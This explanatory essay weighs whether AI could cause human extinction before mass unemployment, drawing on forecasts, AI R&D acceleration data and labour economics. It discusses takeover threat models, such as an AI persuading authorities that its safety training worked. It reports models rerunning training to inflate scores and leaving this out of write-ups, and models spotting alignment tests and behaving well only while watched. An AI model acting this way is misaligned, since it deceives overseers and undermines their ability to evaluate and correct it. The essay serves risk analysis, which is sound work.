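# Whether AI Could Cause Human Extinction Before Mass Unemployment, and How Estimates of the Extinction Risk Compare

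## What the question means: extinction, mass unemployment and "before"

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being while most people still have jobs. In most discussions of advanced AI, job loss is considered the nearer danger, because employers will need fewer people as AI systems get better at office work and then at other work. Human extinction is considered a more distant danger, if it is considered a danger at all.

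The usual assumption that mass unemployment would come before extinction has wide support. Job replacement was still Americans' main fear about AI in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. In February 2026, Citrini, a small equity-research firm, alarmed investors with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, calls the scenario too pessimistic in some respects but still recommends preparing. The expectation is firmer inside the AI industry. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes a near-consensus among insiders at the top companies that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI.

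*Humanity in the Age of AI* classes labour displacement as an observable harm and existential risk as "speculative ideology", on the grounds that none of the phenomena such a catastrophe would need, such as AI that recursively improves itself, had yet appeared. The paper dates from December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. It also compares existential risk with the displacement of some workers today, but the usual order holds only if most people become unable to find work before extinction, which is a much larger change.

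Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, observes in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* that people tend to see lasting unemployment as a near-term problem and AI's world-transforming effects as long-term. He grants that they could be right, but he thinks they underestimate how capable AI must be before it leaves anyone permanently unemployable. He suspects that AI able to threaten humanity's existence could come soon after AI reaches that level, "or even before".

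Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both results measure worry and are not forecasts, and a person can fear extinction while expecting to lose their job long before it.

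### The kinds of AI involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as programming, research, planning and management. This definition excludes physical work such as plumbing, so there could still be many jobs that no machine can do after AGI arrives. Definitions vary, and the wording can shift a forecast by years. Time reports that industry leaders believe they could reach AGI between 2026 and 2035. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker term, "general-purpose AI", for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, a category that includes products already on sale.

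Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and the design of new technology. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Employers adjust slowly, so a takeoff of a few months would give them little time to cut jobs.

Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding behaviour rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something close to but different from what they wanted. For example, a programming system that earns reward whenever tests pass may learn, without any malice, to tamper with the tests. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain the danger through instrumental value. Resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve a different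 objective, so it may come to seek them, though they add that not every capable system must do so.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. "Loss of control" is a broader term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them.

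### Extinction and its neighbours

Extinction means the death of all humans, but some forecasting questions also count a population below 5,000 as extinction, even though as many as 4,999 people could still be alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from a case in which people are still living but can no longer reproduce, because getting from that case to extinction takes further assumptions about biology and technology.

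In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose control of their future for good. People could be healthy, rich and entertained and still be disempowered, if AI systems made every important decision and no vote, strike or revolt could change that. Ordinary delegation is different because people can take the decisions back. A government that lets AI run its tax office, for example, has given up very little control if it can switch to another system next year.

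The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses that idea to distinguish permanent disasters from reversible ones. One of its examples, a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture, does not involve AI.

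Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledges that this is open to question. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. So if AI systems took over and built a flourishing civilisation, and if they were moral agents in Ord's sense, someone could argue that humanity's potential had survived the loss of human control, though many people would find little comfort in that.

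P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. One reason to be wary of these estimates is that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include disempowerment, and the two probabilities can differ widely.

The forecasting studies also ask about a more limited event, AI catastrophe, which they define as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. A pathogen that someone designed with AI and that killed 900 million people would count, although more than seven billion would survive and might well rebuild. A permanent takeover that killed no one would not count. A forecaster's estimate for AI catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than their estimate for existential catastrophe, and should not be used in its place.

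Predicting extinction also takes more argument than predicting a very large disaster. People live in many places and very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. In their account, the events leading to extinction might start with a misaligned system, but they might equally start with people who misuse an AI that works as its makers intended, with a careless organisation, or with competitors who deploy too fast.

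### How much unemployment is "mass" unemployment?

Severe unemployment here means a lasting unemployment rate of roughly 10 to 20%, far above today's. A society could endure this for decades while its economy still depended on human labour. Mass unemployment, which would be new in history, means a lasting state in which AI has displaced most human work and most people who want a job cannot find one.

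Karnofsky's example shows how far apart the levels are. He writes that if AI made truck drivers unnecessary, more than three million Americans would need new jobs, and they would find them, as people have through centuries of automation. To keep those three million out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how AI could cause this by replacing human cognitive work across nearly all domains faster than new industries open up.

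The same paper also warns that a flood of AI labour could push human wages below subsistence. This is a hard case for the definition of mass unemployment, because people might starve while still having jobs of a sort, and unemployment statistics could miss the disaster completely.

The unemployment rate could also miss a milder loss of jobs, because of how statisticians calculate it. They divide the number of jobless people looking for work by the labour force, which is those people plus everyone in work. Someone who stops looking drops out of both numbers. In November 2026, the US economy lost 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to a shrinking labour force, which lost about 178,000 people that month and a million over the year. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs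 in November* (2026) reports that the participation rate, the share of adults in the labour force, fell to 61.8%.

If AI eliminated jobs, the unemployment rate would depend on how many of the people who lost them kept looking for work. In the November proportions, about 618 of every 1,000 adults are in the labour force, of whom 593 have jobs and 25 are looking. If AI eliminated 300 of those jobs, roughly half, and all 300 people kept searching, the unemployment rate would be 325 out of 618, or 53%. If all 300 gave up, it would be 25 out of 318, or 8%, which does not meet the definition of severe unemployment above.

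This is why the definition of mass unemployment refers to people who want a job, whether or not they are still applying for one. Under this definition, if AI made everyone so rich that most people chose to stop working, labor force participation would collapse but there would be no mass unemployment.

### When does extinction "happen"?

The natural way to date extinction is by the deaths, but it can also be dated from the point of no return, after which humans can no longer prevent an existential catastrophe even though it has not yet happened. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used this idea in arguing about AI timelines. The two dates could be days or decades apart. An AI takeover might be complete and irreversible while shops are still open and people are still commuting to work.

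A hypothetical timeline shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Suppose unemployment settles at 12% in 2030. In 2032 AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Those systems then run the economy without much human help, and by 2034 most people who want work cannot find it. The last human dies in 2036.

| | Dating extinction from the last death (2036) | Dating extinction from the point of no return (2032) |
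|---|---|---|
| Severe unemployment (2030) | Unemployment comes first | Unemployment comes first |
| Mass unemployment (2034) | Unemployment comes first | Extinction comes first |

All the cells describe the same events, but two people who agree on every date could still disagree about which came first. In the right-hand column, changing only the threshold changes the answer, because severe unemployment precedes extinction and mass unemployment does not. If the last death came in 2033 instead, the threshold would also change the answer in the left-hand column, because mass unemployment would never arrive.

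Dating extinction by the deaths themselves is easy, but they come too late to be of practical interest. The point of no return is the more relevant date for anyone hoping that job losses will act as a warning, because a warning in 2034 would be useless if humans had lost control in 2032. But people might not notice that point as it passes, and could disagree about its date even afterwards.

### Three claims and five futures

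"Extinction comes before mass unemployment" can mean at least three things:

- Extinction could come first. This needs only a chance too large to dismiss.
- Extinction will probably come first. This needs a chance above 50%.
- If extinction happens, it will probably have come first. This is a claim about the order of events in the futures where AI kills everyone, and it carries no view on how likely those futures are.

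Suppose someone puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10%, and thinks that in eight out of ten such futures most people would still have work when it happened. The chance that extinction comes first is then 8%. This person should accept the conditional claim, with a probability of 80%, but reject the claim that extinction will probably come first. The chance of extinction coming first cannot exceed the chance of extinction, so someone who puts extinction below 50% cannot consistently expect it to come first. Karnofsky's argument is about the order in which capabilities arrive. It supports the "could" claim and lends some weight to the conditional one, but it gives no reason to think extinction is likely.

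The possible futures fall into five cases:

- Extinction first. Most people still have work when AI kills everyone or, on the other dating, when the point of no return passes.
- Mass unemployment first. AI displaces most human work, and extinction follows later.
- Both together. One process takes away people's jobs and their hold on the future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path of this kind, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose first their incomes and then the means to meet basic needs.
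- Only one. In practice this means mass unemployment that humanity survives. Extinction without mass unemployment already sits under "extinction first", since the dead cannot be out of work.
- Neither. People keep their jobs, or find others, and AI does not kill them.

People usually treat extinction and mass unemployment as separate kinds of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, list loss of control among malfunctions and labour-market effects among systemic risks. This is sensible for most purposes, but it makes it easy to overlook a future in which they are the same event.

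Extinction is the probable first event only if "extinction first" is more likely than the other four cases combined. The conditional claim requires much less. "Extinction first" only has to be more likely than "mass unemployment first" and the part of "both together" that ends in extinction, combined, because humanity survives in every other future.

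## The argument that extinction could come first

To put most people out of work, AI would have to be able to do almost every job, and employers everywhere would have to use it. To take control of the world, it might need to do only some things very well, and in only a few places. The argument that extinction could come first grows out of this comparison. Several authors have contributed parts of it, and together the parts come to five premises:

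1. A takeover needs a narrower set of abilities than replacing most workers does.
2. Those abilities may arrive early, because AI companies are concentrating on software and on AI research itself.
3. A takeover needs little adoption of AI by the wider economy.
4. An AI with these abilities may be misaligned.
5. If misaligned AI gains control, every human may die.

The first three premises concern the order of events, and the last two concern whether AI kills anyone at all. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely can accept the first three and still conclude that, if AI ever causes extinction, most people may well have jobs at the time. The claim that extinction will come first needs all five. Suppose someone removes every "may" from the premises and gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%. If each has a 50%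 chance instead, it is about 3%.

### Why a takeover might need fewer abilities

Karnofsky starts with the jobs that automation would leave for low-skilled workers. People who need care may want it from another person. Some physical work requires intricate use of the hands, and he thinks robots are improving more slowly than software. AI companies would pay for training data on the tasks their systems still fail at. Someone would have to interview neighbours for surveys, and a richer public might want food from small, picturesque farms. These jobs could pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer and leave more money to spend on the people who could do them. For low-skilled workers to have no work left that anyone would pay for, AI and robots would have to do everything that, say, 10% of humans can do. Karnofsky thinks this could require human-level language, logic, fine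 motor control and social skill all at once.

Karnofsky uses the name PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI that can do what today's successful scientists and engineers do. He sees a "solid chance" that PASTA arrives before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable, since it might not have to match people at some kinds of movement and social interaction. It could then bring an explosion in productivity, and maybe human extinction, while every worker still had some skill worth paying for. Karnofsky worries that the many people who expect AI to replace low-skilled workers first, and scientists decades later, are assuming that the same things will be hard for AI as for humans.

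Events have supported his last point. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% two months later.

But an AI that can do science may not be able to take over the world. A takeover might also require strategy, persuasion, hacking or military planning, and the AI would face people who were trying to stop it with AI of their own. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, expects AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He points out that developers train AI to do profitable work, not to seize power. He also expects people to rearrange their workplaces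 to get more out of AI, and hopes they will put up defences against a takeover. He therefore gives only about a 15% chance that AI becomes able to disempower humanity while it still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He calls this his shakiest estimate.

By Davidson's reckoning, however, $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, whereas mass unemployment would mean displacing most human work, including manual work. AI would almost certainly pass $3 trillion a year long before that. Accepting Davidson's 15% therefore implies a higher probability, perhaps a much higher one, that AI will become able to disempower humanity before it causes mass unemployment. Even an AI that could do 85% of cognitive tasks might be unable to do most manual jobs. The premise is most defensible in a modest form, which is that a takeover may need most of the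 mental skills in the economy but probably not the manual ones.

### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research is unusually easy to automate. Researchers work at computers, mostly writing code and running experiments, so automating their work doesn't require robots. Their employers own the AI, so they can use it without finding outside customers. When an AI system does some of this work, it helps to build its successor, and if the successor is better at research, the next round goes faster.

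The acceleration could also fade. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, and they need chips to test their ideas. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra research labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson guesses that by the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20 to 40% of those in AI research, making AI progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. If AGI arrives by 2100, he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and a 25% chance that it does so in under one year.

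Part of the loop was already running by June 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that month that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Eleven interviewees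 brought up limits on computing power. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

These interviews are better evidence about what researchers think than about what AI will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and through contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the relevant measurements were made.

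The research group Epoch AI has since tested whether models can come up with a good research idea and carry it through (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the researchers' paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips and asked them to invent something comparable. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

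Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, but they still failed to solve the task fully. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding the published technique. This suggests that both coming up with ideas and implementing them are still bottlenecks. But Epoch tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Forecasters have underestimated this kind of progress before. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a late-2025 survey on how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected, though the test set was so small that this took only a handful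 of correct answers.

### Has the loop started to speed AI up?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for the loop inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing company data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

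If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power is still growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because one unit of growth from computing power plus three from software makes four instead of two.

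Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, experiments and labour matter equally, so the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve three times as fast therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this labour multiple is four to nine at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten now that the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

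The doubling might instead be a one-off benefit of training models to reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No one credited that doubling to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but did in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. This would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence that could decide between the two explanations is in the parts that Anthropic redacted.

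A second measurement came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and note the probability *p* it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, so it falls as the model predicts better.

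Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data come from OpenAI's tests of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Again, AI might not be the cause. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary human research could have appeared all at once. Gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless there is a better one.

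It is also unclear how much a lower loss affects what a finished model can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on a METR note of 5 December. METR's researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

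Klainerman doubts that the loop can ever sustain itself. He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of the machinery that produces them, but compares this to chemists making many of the components of life without assembling a living cell. He argues that today's AI improves at objectives people set, and that no one can write down an objective for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects major advances in AI that need new ideas to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future.

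He may be right about self-sustaining improvement, but the premise requires only that AI becomes very good at research and software before it can do most people's jobs. This could happen with humans still choosing the direction of the research. The larger difficulty is that faster AI research would speed up progress in all of AI's abilities, including robotics and office work, so the abilities needed for a takeover and for mass unemployment would both arrive sooner. Which event came first would then depend on how long each took to happen once AI had the necessary abilities.

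### How a takeover could outrun the economy

Kokotajlo made this argument about delays in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), responding to researchers who use economic growth to judge how close the world is to transformative AI. In his view, faster growth and the point of no return are separate effects of AI's abilities. They may depend on different abilities, and each follows after its own lag. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to show both that the abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar.

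The same reasoning applies to unemployment. Suppose AI becomes able to replace most workers in 2030, but employers take six years to make full use of that ability. Suppose it becomes able to take over in 2032 and needs only one year to do so. The takeover would come in 2033, before mass unemployment would have come in 2036, even though AI was able to replace most workers first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect a shorter lag for a takeover. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To replace workers on a large scale, AI has to cost less than they do, but a single system that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Speeding up the world economy may also require designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms. Politics and war can move faster, and he notes that Hernán Cortés took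 two years to conquer Mexico.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not have to conquer anything, only neutralise the people who would object to it. If its safety training had failed, for example, it could try to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying so. Once no one was trying to stop the AI, its position would improve with time.

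Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to prevent Western dominance, so their point of no return had come well before the economic acceleration.

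He warns against relying on this analogy. It is also limited as a precedent for extinction, because although the conquests killed enormous numbers of people, the survivors kept working, often because they were forced to. The analogy better supports the claim that people could lose control while they still have work to do.

The most direct objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so its economic effects should appear first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable economic acceleration might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks. He thinks that by then AI could easily have automated enough tasks to make at least one kind of takeover possible.

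Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the essay with Kokotajlo but still expected the economy to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products did, so companies could use a new system to speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will spread as slowly as electricity or computers did. Kokotajlo did not change his mind, but he had already written that his arguments "aren't conclusive" and that growth might speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or even years before it.

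Even if Christiano is right about growth, mass unemployment might not come first. An economy can grow very fast while most people still have jobs, particularly if the remaining work is the kind Karnofsky describes. For mass unemployment to come first, short product cycles would have to spread AI to almost all jobs before a takeover, as well as raise growth.

Whether extinction could come before mass unemployment also depends on how widely companies release their best systems. A system kept inside an AI company could help build a much more capable successor without replacing workers elsewhere. Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In their more detailed count, which covers the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep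 such models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

Those who expected internal use mostly said that a company would not want to help its competitors, or would rather use its limited computing power for its own research. The main argument on the other side was that the labs need money. One startup founder pointed out that they have to raise about another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Companies may well do both, by selling weaker versions and keeping the strongest models for themselves. In that case some job losses would come before a takeover, but the wider economy would always run on older AI.

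### Whether such an AI would be misaligned

An AI that could take over might never try, but there is already evidence that developers do not fully control what their models do. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its own out of its write-up. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. OpenAI acknowledges in its published assessment of Sol that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

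A model can cheat on a task without having any goal that outlasts the task, let alone the goal of ruling the world. Current models also do not seem close to causing a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low. Developers also test for misalignment, and they could withhold a model that failed.

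This reassurance depends on the tests continuing to work. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability, in a study that METR lists among its *Notes*. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment test looks fake. A misaligned model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. The feedback loop would give developers less time to find the faults in each model before it helped to build the next. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. All this supports the claim that a very capable AI *may* be misaligned, but it is of little use for estimating how likely that is.

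### From losing control to dying

The last premise has the least evidence, because nothing like it has ever happened. The usual argument is that a misaligned AI might kill people without hating them, to take the land and energy they use or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Kokotajlo adds a stranger case, in which an AI that wants to minimise something and expects other systems to replace it might decide that destroying the world is its best option.

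Some writers think AI will kill people by default. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full recursive self-improvement will probably kill everyone if it arrives as soon as METR's figures suggest, though he allows that it might go well.

Killing everyone would be difficult, and an AI might have no reason to do it. Karnofsky argued that AI might become dangerous while robots were still worse than people at physical work. But an AI that took over at that stage would need people to run its power stations, mines and chip factories, because without them its computers would soon stop. It would have to keep those people alive until it had machines to replace them. If those machines replaced most human workers first, mass unemployment would come before extinction.

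But the AI would not have to replace most human workers. It would need machines only for the jobs that kept it running, which are a small part of the economy. It would need hairdressers, teachers and cooks only to keep the essential workers content, so it would not have to build machines to do their jobs. Most people could therefore still be employed when the AI stopped needing humans. And if we date extinction from the point of no return, the objection fails, because the AI would already have taken control while it still depended on human workers.

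## Why job losses can trail behind capable AI

Kokotajlo's argument about lags depends on employers being slow to replace workers with AI. If they replaced people as soon as AI could do the work, mass unemployment would soon follow, leaving little time for an AI takeover to happen first. There are good economic reasons to expect a delay, and some jobs might survive indefinitely, but each of these reasons stops applying at some point.

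### Slow adoption

Telephone operators once connected every call by hand, plugging cables into a switchboard. The economist Michael Webb, in an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, dates the invention of automatic switching to 1892. By his account, the number of operators kept growing for almost 30 more years and peaked in 1920. AT&T, the monopoly that employed them, was then the largest employer in the United States. Manual switching did not disappear completely until about 1980.

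Webb's explanation is that AT&T had to pay a large fixed cost to convert each exchange. Suppose the equipment costs $1 million and an operator costs $20,000 a year. The equipment would pay for itself in six months at a city exchange with 100 operators, but would take 50 years at a village exchange with one. AT&T therefore began with the big cities, and Webb recalls that the last exchange it converted was on an island with a tiny population.

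An employer can buy AI over the internet without rewiring an exchange, so the fixed cost is often much lower. But someone still has to connect the AI to the company's records, check its work and reorganise the staff around it. According to Webb, electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users. Computers and software made up almost none of America's capital stock in 1970, and only 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

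Laws and professional bodies can add to the delay. Webb found that the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid, with exposure peaking at around the 88th percentile of salaries. They include jobs in law, medicine and accountancy, where professional bodies decide who may practise and can lobby against machines that do the same work. Managers may also have their own reasons to keep people on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, quotes a list by the political writer Richard Hanania that includes having people to boss around and someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

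These delays are shortest where companies face strong competition. A start-up that uses AI from its first day has no staff to reorganise, and it can take customers from older firms that adopt AI slowly. AI that is good enough at office work could also do much of the reorganising itself.

The delay can also end abruptly. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that automation disrupts employment little while the economy is healthy and much more during slowdowns. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward. Some jobs that AI could already do may therefore last only until the next recession.

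### The rest of the job, and the demand for it

Even when a company adopts AI quickly, the AI may do only part of each job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. This can happen only if customers want much more of the product.

Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a company's accounts, and AI takes over nine of them. The accountant can now prepare ten sets of accounts in the time one used to take. Nine out of ten accountants will have no work if customers want the same number of accounts as before, but all of them will stay busy if customers want ten times as many.

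The elasticity of demand, written ε, measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If AI cuts both the human time per unit and the price to a tenth, and ε is constant, customers buy 10^ε times as much and employment changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1). With an ε of 1, employment stays the same. With an ε of 1.5, it roughly triples, and with an ε of 0.5, it falls by about two-thirds. In practice, the price would fall by less than the human time, because the AI and the office also cost money, so demand would have to be more elastic to save the same number of jobs.

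Webb uses cash machines as an example of demand responding strongly enough to offset the jobs lost to automation. Because the machines handed out money, each bank branch needed fewer staff and was cheaper to run. Banks therefore opened so many more branches that the total number of branch staff rose. If a branch needs 12 people instead of 20, for instance, a bank needs two-thirds more branches to employ as many people as before. Branch staff also spent more time on services that cash machines could not provide.

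This mechanism fails if customers soon have all they want. Few companies, for example, would pay for a second set of accounts, however cheap. It also fails once AI does all of the work, because producing even a thousand times as many accounts would then employ no accountants.

So far, most companies seem to be far from that point. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports on a supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Among firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did. Only 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it performed a task no one had been doing.

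In that 10%, however, the share of firms reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. That 7.1% is still only one or two in every thousand US firms, because about a fifth of firms used AI at all.

### Moving to other work

Workers whose jobs do disappear can look for new ones, and a company may be able to shrink without firing anyone. Webb imagines that McDonald's automates all its cooking and serving. Its employees typically leave within about six months, so it could stop hiring and would have almost no employees a year later. Young people would start their careers elsewhere, while older workers in slower-moving industries could keep their jobs until they retired.

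People who can't easily move are the most likely to suffer. Webb describes workers in their forties and fifties in a town with one large employer. When the employer closes, their houses lose value, so they can't afford to move to a city with more jobs. Most people find other work after a big plant closure, but often with a lasting pay cut of around 25%.

Workers who have lost jobs to AI show signs of similar trouble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the new job also tends to be exposed to AI. Workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected.

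If AI improves faster than people can retrain, more of them will be in this position. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who fears that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". The economist Anton Korinek goes further, arguing that intelligent machines would also learn any newly invented jobs and do them more efficiently than people, leaving workers with "nothing to switch to".

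### Comparative advantage

The usual reply to Korinek is that people could have work even if AI were better at everything, because they could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than someone else would. A secretary can have a comparative advantage in typing over a surgeon who types faster, for example, because the surgeon gives up an hour of surgery for every hour she types.

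Suppose an economy has one AI system, ten people and two tasks: writing reports and teaching lessons. The AI is 100 times as productive as a person at writing reports and five times as productive at teaching.

| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

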